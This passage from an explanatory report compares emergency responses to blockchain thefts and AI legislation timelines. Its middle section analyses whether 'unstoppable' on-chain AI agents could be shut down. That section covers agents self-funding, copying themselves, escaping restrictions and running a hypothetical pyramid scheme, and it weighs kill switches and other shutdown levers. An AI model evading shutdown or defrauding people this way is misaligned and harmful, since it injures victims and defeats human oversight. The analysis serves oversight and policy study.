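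Turnout was low in at least one large group of miners. A user in the forum thread *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* (2016) added up the votes on Ethpool, a mining pool. Miners with 75% of the pool's power had not voted, and only 19% had voted in favour. The pool still planned to put all its power, including the non-voters' share, behind the fork because supporters led among the votes cast, even though the official scheme counted non-votes as votes against.

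The soft fork never took effect, because it would have let attackers waste miners' computing time without paying fees. Normally a miner collects a fee for every step of computation in a transaction, even one that fails. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and discard it without a fee if it did. Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer science blog, pointed out that an attacker could keep sending transactions that did heavy computation and touched The DAO only at the end, so miners would produce mostly empty blocks. Scanning the code beforehand wouldn't have helped, since simple scans are easy to fool and thorough ones can take longer than running the transaction.

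In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) confirmed the flaw on June 28, two days before the vote was due to close, and suggested that miners vote against the fork. He said there was no immediate urgency because, as far as the developers knew, nobody could withdraw the ether before July 14.

That left a hard fork. Wilcke (2016) published the plan on July 15 in *To fork or not to fork*. The developers would use carbonvote, which weighted votes by the ether behind them, to choose the default setting in Geth, a popular Ethereum client. They would count the votes at block 1,894,000. Ethereum was adding roughly 6,000 blocks a day, so it would reach that block around July 16, one day after the announcement. Operators could override the default, but anyone without a strong opinion would probably follow it.

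The fork took place at block 1,920,000 on July 20. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' contracts into a recovery contract, and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. Investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether, and they withdrew about 43% of the money within hours, according to CoinDesk.

Developers could build this fork quickly because it contained so little. According to *EIP-779*, the formal record of the fork (Detrio, 2017), it left Ethereum's rules unchanged and only transferred balances from a list of accounts. Choosing a remedy took most of the 33 days. The soft fork software appeared after 7 days and failed 4 days later. The hard fork plan followed 17 days after that, and the fork was activated 5 days later.

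### Why 33 days was fast enough

The creation window closed on July 14, six days before the fork, so the lock alone doesn't explain why the ether was still there. Hacking Distributed said the attacker could not begin to extract the money before the window ended. According to WithSecure, a split also required a proposal at least seven days in advance. If the attacker had to make another proposal, the attacker could have withdrawn the ether on about July 21, one day after the fork.

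Events on the original chain suggest that the attacker needed longer than that. A minority of users kept this chain going as Ethereum Classic, where nobody reversed the theft. Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, reports that the attacker could sell coins there only from about September 2, 77 days after the theft. But the attacker may have been in no hurry, and the developers were right to work to the earlier date.

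The lock gave the community time to try one remedy, discover that it was broken and prepare another. If the ether had gone to an ordinary account, the attacker could have sold it within minutes, and the soft fork, due 13 days after the theft, would have come too late. By then innocent buyers would have owned the coins, and reversing the theft would have meant taking the coins from them or undoing a long chain of later trades.

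This was more luck than planning. The creation window existed to let other people buy into a new child DAO, and only happened to work like a timelock, an enforced wait before an action takes effect. WithSecure infers from the seven-day rule that the attacker had proposed the split by June 10. That gave a week's warning, but nobody could use it because splitting was a normal thing for an investor to do.

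The hard fork helped investors less than the size of the theft suggests. Friendly hackers had already secured most of the fund, and Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would get back 0.70 ether for each ether invested if the soft fork permanently trapped the attacker's share. The hard fork recovered the remaining 30% and removed the risk of further attacks, but it split the network. Even after the fork, the attacker still had about 5% of all Ethereum Classic coins in September 2016, worth around $7 million.

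### Bitcoin's overflow bug

On August 15, 2010, a Bitcoin transaction created about 184 billion coins, almost 9,000 times as many as should ever exist. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a sum too large for that space can wrap round and become negative. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) explains that the software checked each of the transaction's two payments but didn't check whether their sum had overflowed. The negative total was less than the half a bitcoin that went in, so the software approved the transaction.

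The developer Jeff Garzik noticed the strange block about an hour later, at 18:08 UTC. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, told users not to trust any transaction made after 17:05 UTC, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin v0.3.10* (2010). Within hours, Nakamoto released a corrected version as a soft fork.

Installing the fix didn't immediately remove the coins, because miners who hadn't upgraded kept extending the bad chain. Bitcoin nodes follow the valid chain with the most computational work behind it, so the corrected chain had to overtake the bad one. According to Learn Bitcoin, an educational site, the corrected chain's first block was mined at 23:53 UTC, and the chain took the lead at 08:20 the next morning. Finding and fixing the bug had taken just under seven hours, and getting enough of the network to adopt the fix took another eight and a half.

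Nodes then discarded the bad block and the 52 built on top of it, and the false coins disappeared. Hardly anyone had a reason to object. The transaction's only real input was half a bitcoin, which Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* says appears to have come from a faucet, a site that gave away small amounts of bitcoin. People whose payments were in the discarded blocks did have to wait for miners to include those payments again.

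Reversing 15 hours of Bitcoin's history would be far more disruptive today. Exchanges and businesses now treat a payment as final after a few blocks, so many would already have handed over goods or other currencies for payments that the reversal erased.

### Frozen by accident, frozen on purpose

Ethereum's community did not treat the DAO fork as a general precedent. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract that many digital wallets made by the company Parity depended on. Nobody had stolen the ether in those wallets, but the owners could no longer move it. A fork could have restored access, much as the DAO fork had, but the community declined to do it. The ether was certain to stay where it was, so there was no deadline for a decision, and the refusal harmed only the owners.

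Newer networks have been more willing to intervene. In May 2025 thieves robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the thieves' addresses, which trapped most of the money. About a week later they approved a change that let them return it without the thieves' signatures. They could not freeze or return the part that had already moved to Ethereum. This kind of freeze avoids the flaw in Ethereum's abandoned soft fork, because a validator can see who sent a transaction before running it.

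Berachain, another young network, stopped completely. On November 3, 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Balancer, a widely copied exchange, and took about $128 million across several blockchains. About $12 million of that came from Berachain's own exchange, which used Balancer's code. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) reports that validators agreed to halt the chain while developers prepared a fork.

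By that night many validators had installed the new software, which prevented the addresses holding the stolen tokens from moving them off the network. But the chain couldn't restart until the companies that connect wallets and applications to the network had upgraded too, according to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025). The operator of a trading bot had the stolen money. He described himself as a "white hat", or friendly hacker, and offered to sign transactions returning it once the chain was running.

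A halt is the least selective form of containment. Berachain's halt stopped the thief from moving the money, but it also stopped every other user from making payments, and it did not affect the $116 million taken elsewhere. The attack was already over by then. On Ethereum, the thief had set up and carried out the theft in two transactions within about 90 seconds.

### The Arbitrum freeze

On April 18, 2026, thieves robbed KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have locked up. Messages between two blockchains needed approval from only one verifier, and the thieves forged one to obtain rsETH worth about $292 million. They then used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from lending services, according to Travers Smith. They moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum.

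Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 members, and any nine of them can change its core contracts immediately. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council froze the thieves' ether. It replaced Arbitrum's inbox, the contract on Ethereum that receives messages for the network, with a version that could send a transaction in somebody else's name. The council used this version to move the ether from the thieves' address to one that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock, and then restored the original inbox. All this happened in one transaction, so if any step had failed, none would have taken effect. No other user's funds moved, and the network kept running.

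The notice dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 21, but this must be a mistake, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported the freeze almost 23 hours earlier, at 12:26 a.m. that day. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on April 20, which is consistent with The Block's report. The council therefore acted between two and three days after the theft.

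The transaction itself must have taken little of that time. Council member Griff Green said the members spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the freeze, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). Contributors also had to work out a safe method, and law enforcement supplied information about who the thieves were. Nine of the 12 members voted for the freeze.

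The freeze secured about 24% of the stolen funds. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the thieves moved about $175 million into two new wallets and began passing it through services that hide the money's origin. This activity picked up shortly after Arbitrum's freeze, which may have prompted them to hurry. A community that needed 33 days to act would have had nothing left to recover.

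Deciding who should get the frozen ether took much longer than freezing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported on May 8 that 90.96% of votes favoured sending it to a fund for the victims. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* lists a three-day delay and a further vote of about two weeks among the steps that remained.

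On May 1, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a notice that blocked the release of the money. Preliminary findings had linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and the lawyers argued that the money was now North Korean property that their clients could claim. The Defiant reports that a court later let the vote go ahead while the dispute over ownership continued.

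### What makes an emergency response fast

| Case | Time to containment | Time to final remedy | Who had to agree | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin bug, 2010 | About 15 hours | The same | Miners with most of the computing power | All |
| The DAO, 2016 | None needed, because of the lock | 33 days | Most miners and users | Practically all, on the main chain |
| Parity, 2017 | None needed | Never | Most of the community | None |
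| Sui and Cetus, 2025 | Hours | About a week to approve the return | Validators | Most |
| Berachain, 2025 | Same day | Fork software ready the same day | Validators | Holder offered to return about $12 million |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | Two to three days | Still in dispute in May 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | About 24% frozen |

Six well-known cases suggest that the number of deciders matters less than it seems, but they can't prove what causes a fast response, particularly since successful rescues get more attention than thefts nobody tried to reverse. Bitcoin's miners, a group anyone could join, finished in less time than Arbitrum's council of 12 needed to act. It helped that Bitcoin was tiny in 2010 and its creator was still writing the software. The miners also had nothing to argue about, because everyone knew that the supply could never exceed 21 million coins.

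The council's decision was harder because it had to be confident that it had the right address, that its method would not damage the network, and that taking somebody's money without their signature was justified. The debate took only days because the council had just 12 members. The same argument about The DAO involved the whole Ethereum community and lasted a month.

Small groups help most when the facts are clear and the action is easy to reverse. Berachain's validators could halt the chain within hours partly because they could restart it later and users would have lost only time. Returning money is harder to reverse, and the communities that froze funds quickly all needed longer to decide what to do with them.

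When an asset stays put, even a slow response can work, but the Parity case suggests that this can also remove the pressure to respond at all. Thieves also learn from these episodes. The DAO's attacker was bound by the contract's rules, but a thief who can choose where to send stolen money can avoid networks whose validators or councils have frozen funds before. The KelpDAO thieves had put only about a quarter of their takings on Arbitrum.

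Communities can also limit how much money might need rescuing. On the day of the DAO theft, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into a single contract until the tools for finding bugs improved. A theft of that size might not have justified a fork. He made an exception for systems whose value already depended on community agreement, since the community could easily fork those if something went wrong.

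### The dispute over immutability

Many people use blockchains because nobody is supposed to be able to reverse a transaction or take an account's money without its private key. Opponents of the DAO fork summed this up as "code is law". They argued that the attacker had used the contract exactly as written, and that altering the ledger, even to undo a crime, would destroy what made it valuable. Morris reports that they also saw a conflict of interest, because some of the influential people lobbying for the fork had invested their own money in The DAO.

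Todd (2016), in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, criticised the pressure on the community to agree. He described what looked like a veiled threat from Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's code, which had publicly asked for the identity of anyone organising opposition. He wanted ether holders to decide by vote. The developers eventually held one, but they counted the votes about a day after the formal announcement, which was a weak safeguard against the influence that worried him.

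Critics of the Arbitrum freeze similarly asked how the network could be decentralised if a council could take 30,766 ether from an account overnight. Robby Greenfield, who supported the freeze, wrote in a reply to the council's notice that the power to act in anyone's name was not limited to recovering stolen money. The council had removed the function that allowed this after the freeze, but could add it again whenever nine members agreed.

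The people who intervened don't really deny this. Berachain's co-founder conceded that his network was less decentralised than Ethereum, but argued that protecting users' deposits was still the responsible choice. Green argued that doing nothing would have let the thieves win. Another supporter on Arbitrum's forum added that waiting for a full vote would have lost the money, which seems right given how soon the thieves moved the rest.

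The critics are therefore right that a fast rescue reveals a concentration of power, though that power was useful, as the intervenors say. Whether users had accepted it remains in dispute. Travers Smith notes that the council's ability to move funds seems to have been part of Arbitrum's design, but that many users may not have known about it. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* argues that a network with a security council should publish in advance the conditions under which it will act. That would answer the complaint that users were surprised, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want no such power to exist.

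A security council that can act quickly to save money can also lose it quickly if attackers deceive its members. On April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO theft, attackers tricked members of the security council at Drift, an exchange on Solana, into signing approvals that gave the attackers administrative control. They took about $285 million in 12 minutes. Drift had no timelock to delay such changes, so nobody had a chance to notice and object.

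The power to intervene can also lead to court orders and lawsuits. After a 2022 theft from the Wormhole service, the English High Court ordered the company behind another application, Oasis, to use a known weakness in its own code to retrieve stolen assets. In a separate case over lost Bitcoin, the Court of Appeal treated how much control developers have over a network as central to whether they owe its users any duty. A community that has moved money in an emergency may find it harder to persuade a judge that it can't, and anyone whose account it freezes by mistake has an identifiable party to sue.

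People who disagree with a hard fork can keep using the old ledger, as the users of Ethereum Classic did, an option they don't have when a council decides. Arbitrum has no second version of the network in which the freeze never happened, so users who object can only try to change the council's powers or take their money elsewhere.

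## Could a hard fork stop an AI agent that runs on a blockchain?

A hard fork could take an AI agent's money or disable its contracts on one blockchain, but it couldn't turn the agent off. People call these agents "on-chain" because they hold accounts and publish contracts on a blockchain. The AI model that makes their decisions runs on ordinary computers elsewhere, so changing the blockchain's rules doesn't shut it down.

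### What an on-chain agent consists of

The model usually runs on rented computers, often inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter. The agent has a wallet that holds its private keys. If the secure hardware generated those keys, the developer may never have seen them. The agent may also publish smart contracts that issue a token or collect payments, and these keep working whether or not the model is running.

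*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he that had an Ethereum wallet and an account on the social network X. Secure hardware generated the credentials for both and kept them sealed, so no developer could act as the agent during the experiment. A timed release let people recover the credentials later.

Secure hardware can also prove that an agent is running the expected code on a genuine device and that its keys haven't leaked, according to *The Agent Economy* (2026). This proof doesn't show that the code is safe.

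An agent has to pay for its computers and its transactions. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, write that it can't die, even if it goes bankrupt. It freezes when its wallet can't cover the next transaction, and it can start again if anyone adds money, even decades later. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that some services already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. But the technology is still young. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final, although developers often use drafts.

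### What happened on Spore.fun

The best-documented example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents had to fund themselves and could create new agents. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which rents out secure hardware, launched it on December 25, 2024. Each agent issued a meme coin, a token whose value depends mostly on its popularity, promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created new agents by copying the original agent's settings with random changes. An agent whose coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

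Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the tokens on the Solana blockchain and held two interviews with the developers. They found that the basic cycle worked. The agents issued coins, attracted buyers and produced 13 descendants over four generations. But by May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

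People influenced the agents at almost every stage. Human traders and their bots largely determined whether a coin reached $500,000. Some bots bought up the supply of a new coin in the same block it appeared in, leaving little for ordinary buyers, and the developers twice rewrote the launch process to protect the agents. Trolls repeated insults until an agent stored them in its memory and began to echo them. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend any account it considered inauthentic. The developers could also end any agent at will with a kill switch.

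Phala nonetheless advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* wrongly cites the experiment as an example of agents operating "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu and Rong describe both the kill switch and X's power over the agents, and conclude that the agents' independence was provisional.

Spore.fun shows that software can raise money from strangers, pay for its own computing and start copies of itself under rules that people wrote beforehand. But Hu and Rong don't report any agent finding a new host on its own or surviving an attempt to shut it down. An agent would need both abilities to be called "unstoppable", and both remain speculative.

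### Why cryptocurrency could make an agent harder to stop

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that an agent with cryptocurrency can do kinds of harm it couldn't do with a bank account. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, and a government can order it to, but generally nobody can do either on a blockchain. Addresses don't reveal who owns them, so investigators may struggle to trace a harmful contract to an agent or even to tell that an agent was involved. Contracts also pay out automatically once their conditions are met, which could help an agent hire people who would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

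The main example is an agent told to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Even if somebody shuts down the agent, the contract can keep attracting victims because nobody can delete it.

The real cases they cite support the claim that mistakes are hard to reverse, but aren't evidence that agents resist being stopped. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. A bank might have recalled both payments.

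Marino and Juels consider the objection that AI agents' crimes on a blockchain are the same ones people already commit. They reply that agents can operate at a larger scale, make errors of their own and seek money to pursue some other goal. For a hard fork, the objection is mostly right, because a contract is equally hard to remove whether a person or an agent wrote it. The difference matters more for law enforcement. Police can arrest a person who runs a pyramid scheme, which usually ends that person's other schemes too. With an agent, they have to find the computers it runs on or somebody who is responsible for it.

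Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey whose editors include Juels. They write that one might arise if somebody deploys an agent specifically to persist, or if an agent that provides an ordinary service escapes its restrictions and copies itself. They also doubt that existing financial rules would help much, since those rules apply to whoever operates a service. If no person directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear who the operator would be.

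### How far the evidence supports "unstoppable"

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that an agent can inherit resistance to human control from the infrastructure it runs on. This is true of the agent's contracts, but much less so of its model. Allen and colleagues distinguish three properties that a secure computer might have: keeping data confidential, running programs without tampering, and staying available. Blockchains are strong on availability. Secure hardware mainly provides the other two, so a computing provider that can't read an agent's keys can still unplug the machine.

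Hu and Fangting overlook this when they write that no party involved can stop a sovereign agent. The model would be hard to stop only if it could keep running elsewhere after one provider cut it off. Hu and Rong suggest in their Spore.fun study that agents could move between providers in a decentralised market for computing, but they don't report an agent doing so in response to a shutdown.

In tests, AI models have made working copies of themselves on the same machine, but copying themselves onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", according to a survey by Allen and colleagues. The models managed many of the separate steps but not the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. The survey dates from August 2026 and relies on older tests, so newer models may do better.

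In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI's agents didn't copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or try to obtain replacement computers, according to Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *on the loose*. OpenAI could therefore stop them by shutting down its own systems. The agents may not have tried to copy themselves, so this doesn't prove they couldn't. The essay predicts that sooner or later there will be agents that can pay for their own computers and that no one can shut down from a single place. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also calls agents that sustain and extend their own operation a near-term possibility.

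They may be right, but their claim is a forecast. The evidence so far supports only that a harmful contract can survive every attempt to delete it short of a fork, and that an agent spread across several services may be difficult for any one company to stop. No one has documented an agent that no combination of companies could stop.

### A pyramid scheme on Ethereum

Suppose an agent runs Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme on Ethereum. The contract holds $20 million in ether and takes in $100,000 a day from new victims. The agent also has $5 million in ether in its own wallet and $10 million on Solana. Its model runs on a rented computer, and nobody knows who deployed it.

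Past cases give a rough idea of how long each stage of the response loop would take if Ethereum's community decided on a hard fork.

| Stage | Faster estimate | Slower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About an hour, as with Bitcoin's 2010 bug | 14 days, Mandiant's median for intrusions |
| Understand | The same day, as with The DAO | About a day, as at OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Decide | 28 days from the start of the harm, as with The DAO | 28 days more |
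| Carry out | 5 days, as with The DAO | About a month, as with Fusaka |
| **Total before the fork takes effect** | **33 days** | **About 73 days** |

The faster total includes detection and understanding in the 28 days, because people noticed The DAO's attacker on the first day. Even the slower estimate for detection may be too short, since a pyramid scheme looks healthy as long as new money keeps arriving. But the community could disable the contract without first working out whether an AI or a person was behind it.

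New victims would lose $3.3 million over 33 days and $7.3 million over 73. The fork would still prevent later losses, which could be its main benefit if the contract might otherwise run for years. The fork could also return whatever remained in the contract, but the agent could withdraw the $20 million in one transaction if the code allowed it, and could move the $5 million in its wallet just as quickly. The fork would protect only money that the contract's rules kept in place, as they did in The DAO.

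An Ethereum hard fork would not affect the $10 million on Solana, and the model could publish another contract that the fork didn't cover. If some users refused the fork and kept running the old chain, the agent would keep its ether on that chain, as The DAO's attacker did on Ethereum Classic.

A fork could stop an agent indirectly if all its money were on the forked chain. The provider would presumably cut the agent off once it had used up any computing it had paid for in advance. Spore.fun's agents were vulnerable to this because they paid their rent from the proceeds of their tokens. The agent in this example could keep paying with its money on Solana, and any agent could resume if a supporter paid its bills.

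Anyone could confirm within minutes that the fork had moved the ether and disabled the contract. But Ethereum's records would not show whether the model had stopped running or was only inactive on that chain.

Both estimates also assume that the community agrees to fork, which is unlikely. Ethereum's users refused to fork for the owners of the frozen Parity wallets, and they didn't do it after the $292 million KelpDAO theft either. A $20 million pyramid scheme would be a much weaker case for one.

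### Who could act sooner

Several companies could act within hours without changing any blockchain's rules, although each controls only part of what the agent needs.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Likely speed | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a kill switch | The model | Hours, judging by OpenAI's 2.5 hours from review to shutdown in September 2026 | Published contracts |
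| Computing provider | Any copy on its machines | Minutes after a decision, in principle | Contracts, money and copies elsewhere |
| Secure-hardware maker | The agent's ability to prove what it is running | Unknown | A model that is already running |
| Exchange or custodial wallet | Money in its care | Minutes after a decision, in principle | Money held anywhere else |
| Stablecoin issuer | Its own tokens | Minutes after a decision, in principle | Ether and other currencies |
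| Validators or a security council | Accounts and contracts on one network | Hours to three days in past cases | The model and other networks |
| A whole community, by hard fork | The same | 33 days for The DAO | The same |

The entries marked "in principle" describe only how long the action itself should take. Noticing the problem, identifying the right target and persuading the company to act could take far longer, as they did at OpenAI in July.

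The computing provider is the most useful of these for stopping the agent, because the model can't make decisions without a computer. But it's hard to find out which provider the agent uses, because the blockchain doesn't record where a model runs. Marino and Juels acknowledge, though, that the public ledger sometimes helps investigators identify the people behind an address. A provider may also be unable to see what a sealed program is doing, and would then have to rely on outside evidence. A provider that cuts off every accused customer will sometimes shut down harmless ones.

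A kill switch is simpler than a hard fork if the developer is known and willing to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody anticipated those events, which is difficult when an agent acts independently in unfamiliar situations.

Stablecoins are tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Allen and colleagues report that the two best-known issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. An issuer can freeze its tokens on every blockchain where it issues them, while a fork changes only one blockchain. Agents usually pay each other in stablecoins, so a freeze might stop an agent from paying its bills. Exchanges and custodial wallets, which keep customers' keys for them, can block money only when it passes through their systems. Marino and Juels caution that none of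 these controls is complete.

Hardware makers probably have the least direct influence. They can withdraw the certificates used to prove a device is genuine, and services that require this proof would then reject the agent. But this doesn't switch off the processor, and withdrawing certificates for a whole product line would disrupt many innocent users.

Other companies could make the agent less effective through what Hu and Fangting compare to a quarantine. Websites would stop listing the agent's contracts, and the services that supply contracts with outside information would refuse to serve it. In the pyramid scheme, a warning in popular wallet software might protect potential victims weeks before a fork could. X could have similarly weakened Spore.fun's agents, which depended on publicity for their income.

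Most of these powers belong to private companies, and a company that can cut off a dangerous agent within minutes can do the same to a lawful customer. A hard fork is too slow to be a good way to stop an agent, but it may be useful after someone else has stopped it.

If a provider shuts down the machine that holds an agent's keys and no other copy of them exists, nobody may be able to move the victims' ether left in the agent's wallet. The ether would be stuck, much like the ether in the Parity wallets, so the community could take months to decide whether to return it.

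## Laws, regulators and expert committees

The companies that could cut off a harmful agent within hours can also decide not to. A law can require them to act, or at least to report what happened, but only after a legislature has passed it and its duties apply. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply only after a wait about as long as the Act took to pass.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each settle on their own version, then negotiate and approve a common text. For the AI Act, the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the Commission's proposal to April 21, 2021, and the Council's version to December 6, 2022. Parliament adopted its version on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial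 Intelligence Act* (2023). The Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on December 9, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates.

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both institutions settle their positions | April 21, 2021 | June 14, 2023 | Nearly 26 months |
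| Negotiation | June 14, 2023 | December 9, 2023 | Nearly 6 months |
| Final text, votes and publication | December 9, 2023 | August 1, 2024 | Nearly 8 months |
| Wait for duties on general-purpose models | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2025 | 12 months |
| Wait for the power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | 12 months |
| Wait for the main high-risk duties | August 1, 2024 | December 2, 2027 | 40 months |
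| Wait for high-risk duties on AI in regulated products | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2028 | 48 months |

The AI Act took a little over 39 months to make, and most of that time passed before the Council and Parliament could start negotiating. The Council spent part of that time arguing about what counts as AI. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes how governments narrowed the definition to machine learning and to systems based on logic or stored knowledge. The Commission had published a white paper on AI in 2020, so the work began well before the proposal.

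Some of the waiting afterwards was useful, because national governments had to name authorities and set penalties, and companies needed time to change their products. The wait was also shorter for some rules, such as the EU's bans on certain uses of AI, which applied after six months.

The one-year gap between when the duties on general-purpose models took effect and when they could be enforced is harder to defend. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that companies making the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission about them and assess and reduce their systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) points out that the Commission could not investigate a company, order it to correct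 a problem or fine it until August 2, 2026. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems three weeks before the Commission gained these powers.

The main high-risk duties were also due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, the Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, and the EU published it on July 24, "at the very last minute", in the words of Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. It took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

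The institutions that had needed 39 months for the Act therefore amended it in about eight. The amendment was much smaller, but the deadline also helped, because if the negotiators had missed it, companies would have had to follow rules that the EU had already decided to postpone.

The postponement added 16 months to the wait. A problem that doubled every four months would grow 16-fold in that time, and one that doubled every seven months would grow about fivefold. Those figures probably overstate the harm from the delay, because many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, don't become more harmful as fast as the best models improve.

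### The redraft for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, but the maker of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to assess loan applications.

The Council was the first to deal with AI systems that have many possible uses. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that the Council's December 2022 version had a new section on them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the governments must have noticed the gap before then.

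The European Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act when ChatGPT became popular. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reports that new systems prompted the members leading the work to address general-purpose AI, and that some members wanted a separate law for it. The committee postponed its vote several times before the political groups agreed on April 27, 2023. The version Parliament adopted in June added safety and transparency rules for foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

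Parliament voted only six and a half months after ChatGPT's release, so the redraft can't have delayed the vote by more than that. It may have caused further delay later. In November 2023 the negotiations nearly failed because France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models.

Even so, rewriting the text took much less time than putting it into effect. The duties on general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could enforce them after 44 months. If Parliament had ignored ChatGPT and voted in December 2022, the law might have arrived half a year sooner, but with weaker rules for the technology people were most worried about.

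### State laws in the United States

American states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Law | Signed | First duties | Wait after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 3 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 12 months |
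| Illinois, SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027: file a disclosure statement | 6 months |
| | | January 1, 2028: publish a safety framework and hire auditors | 18 months |

Illinois passed its law quickly by reusing a bill already before the legislature. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* shows that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans. Senators later replaced its entire text with rules for AI. They passed the new version on May 21, 2026, and the legislature adopted it eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

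Copying legislative text also saved lawmakers time. Parts of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match almost word for word. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Of the two, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

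New York's law took longer because its governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted changes. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and she signed it six months later on condition that they amend it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She approved the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

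The original law would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after signing. The amendment improved the drafting but delayed the effective date by more than nine months, to January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

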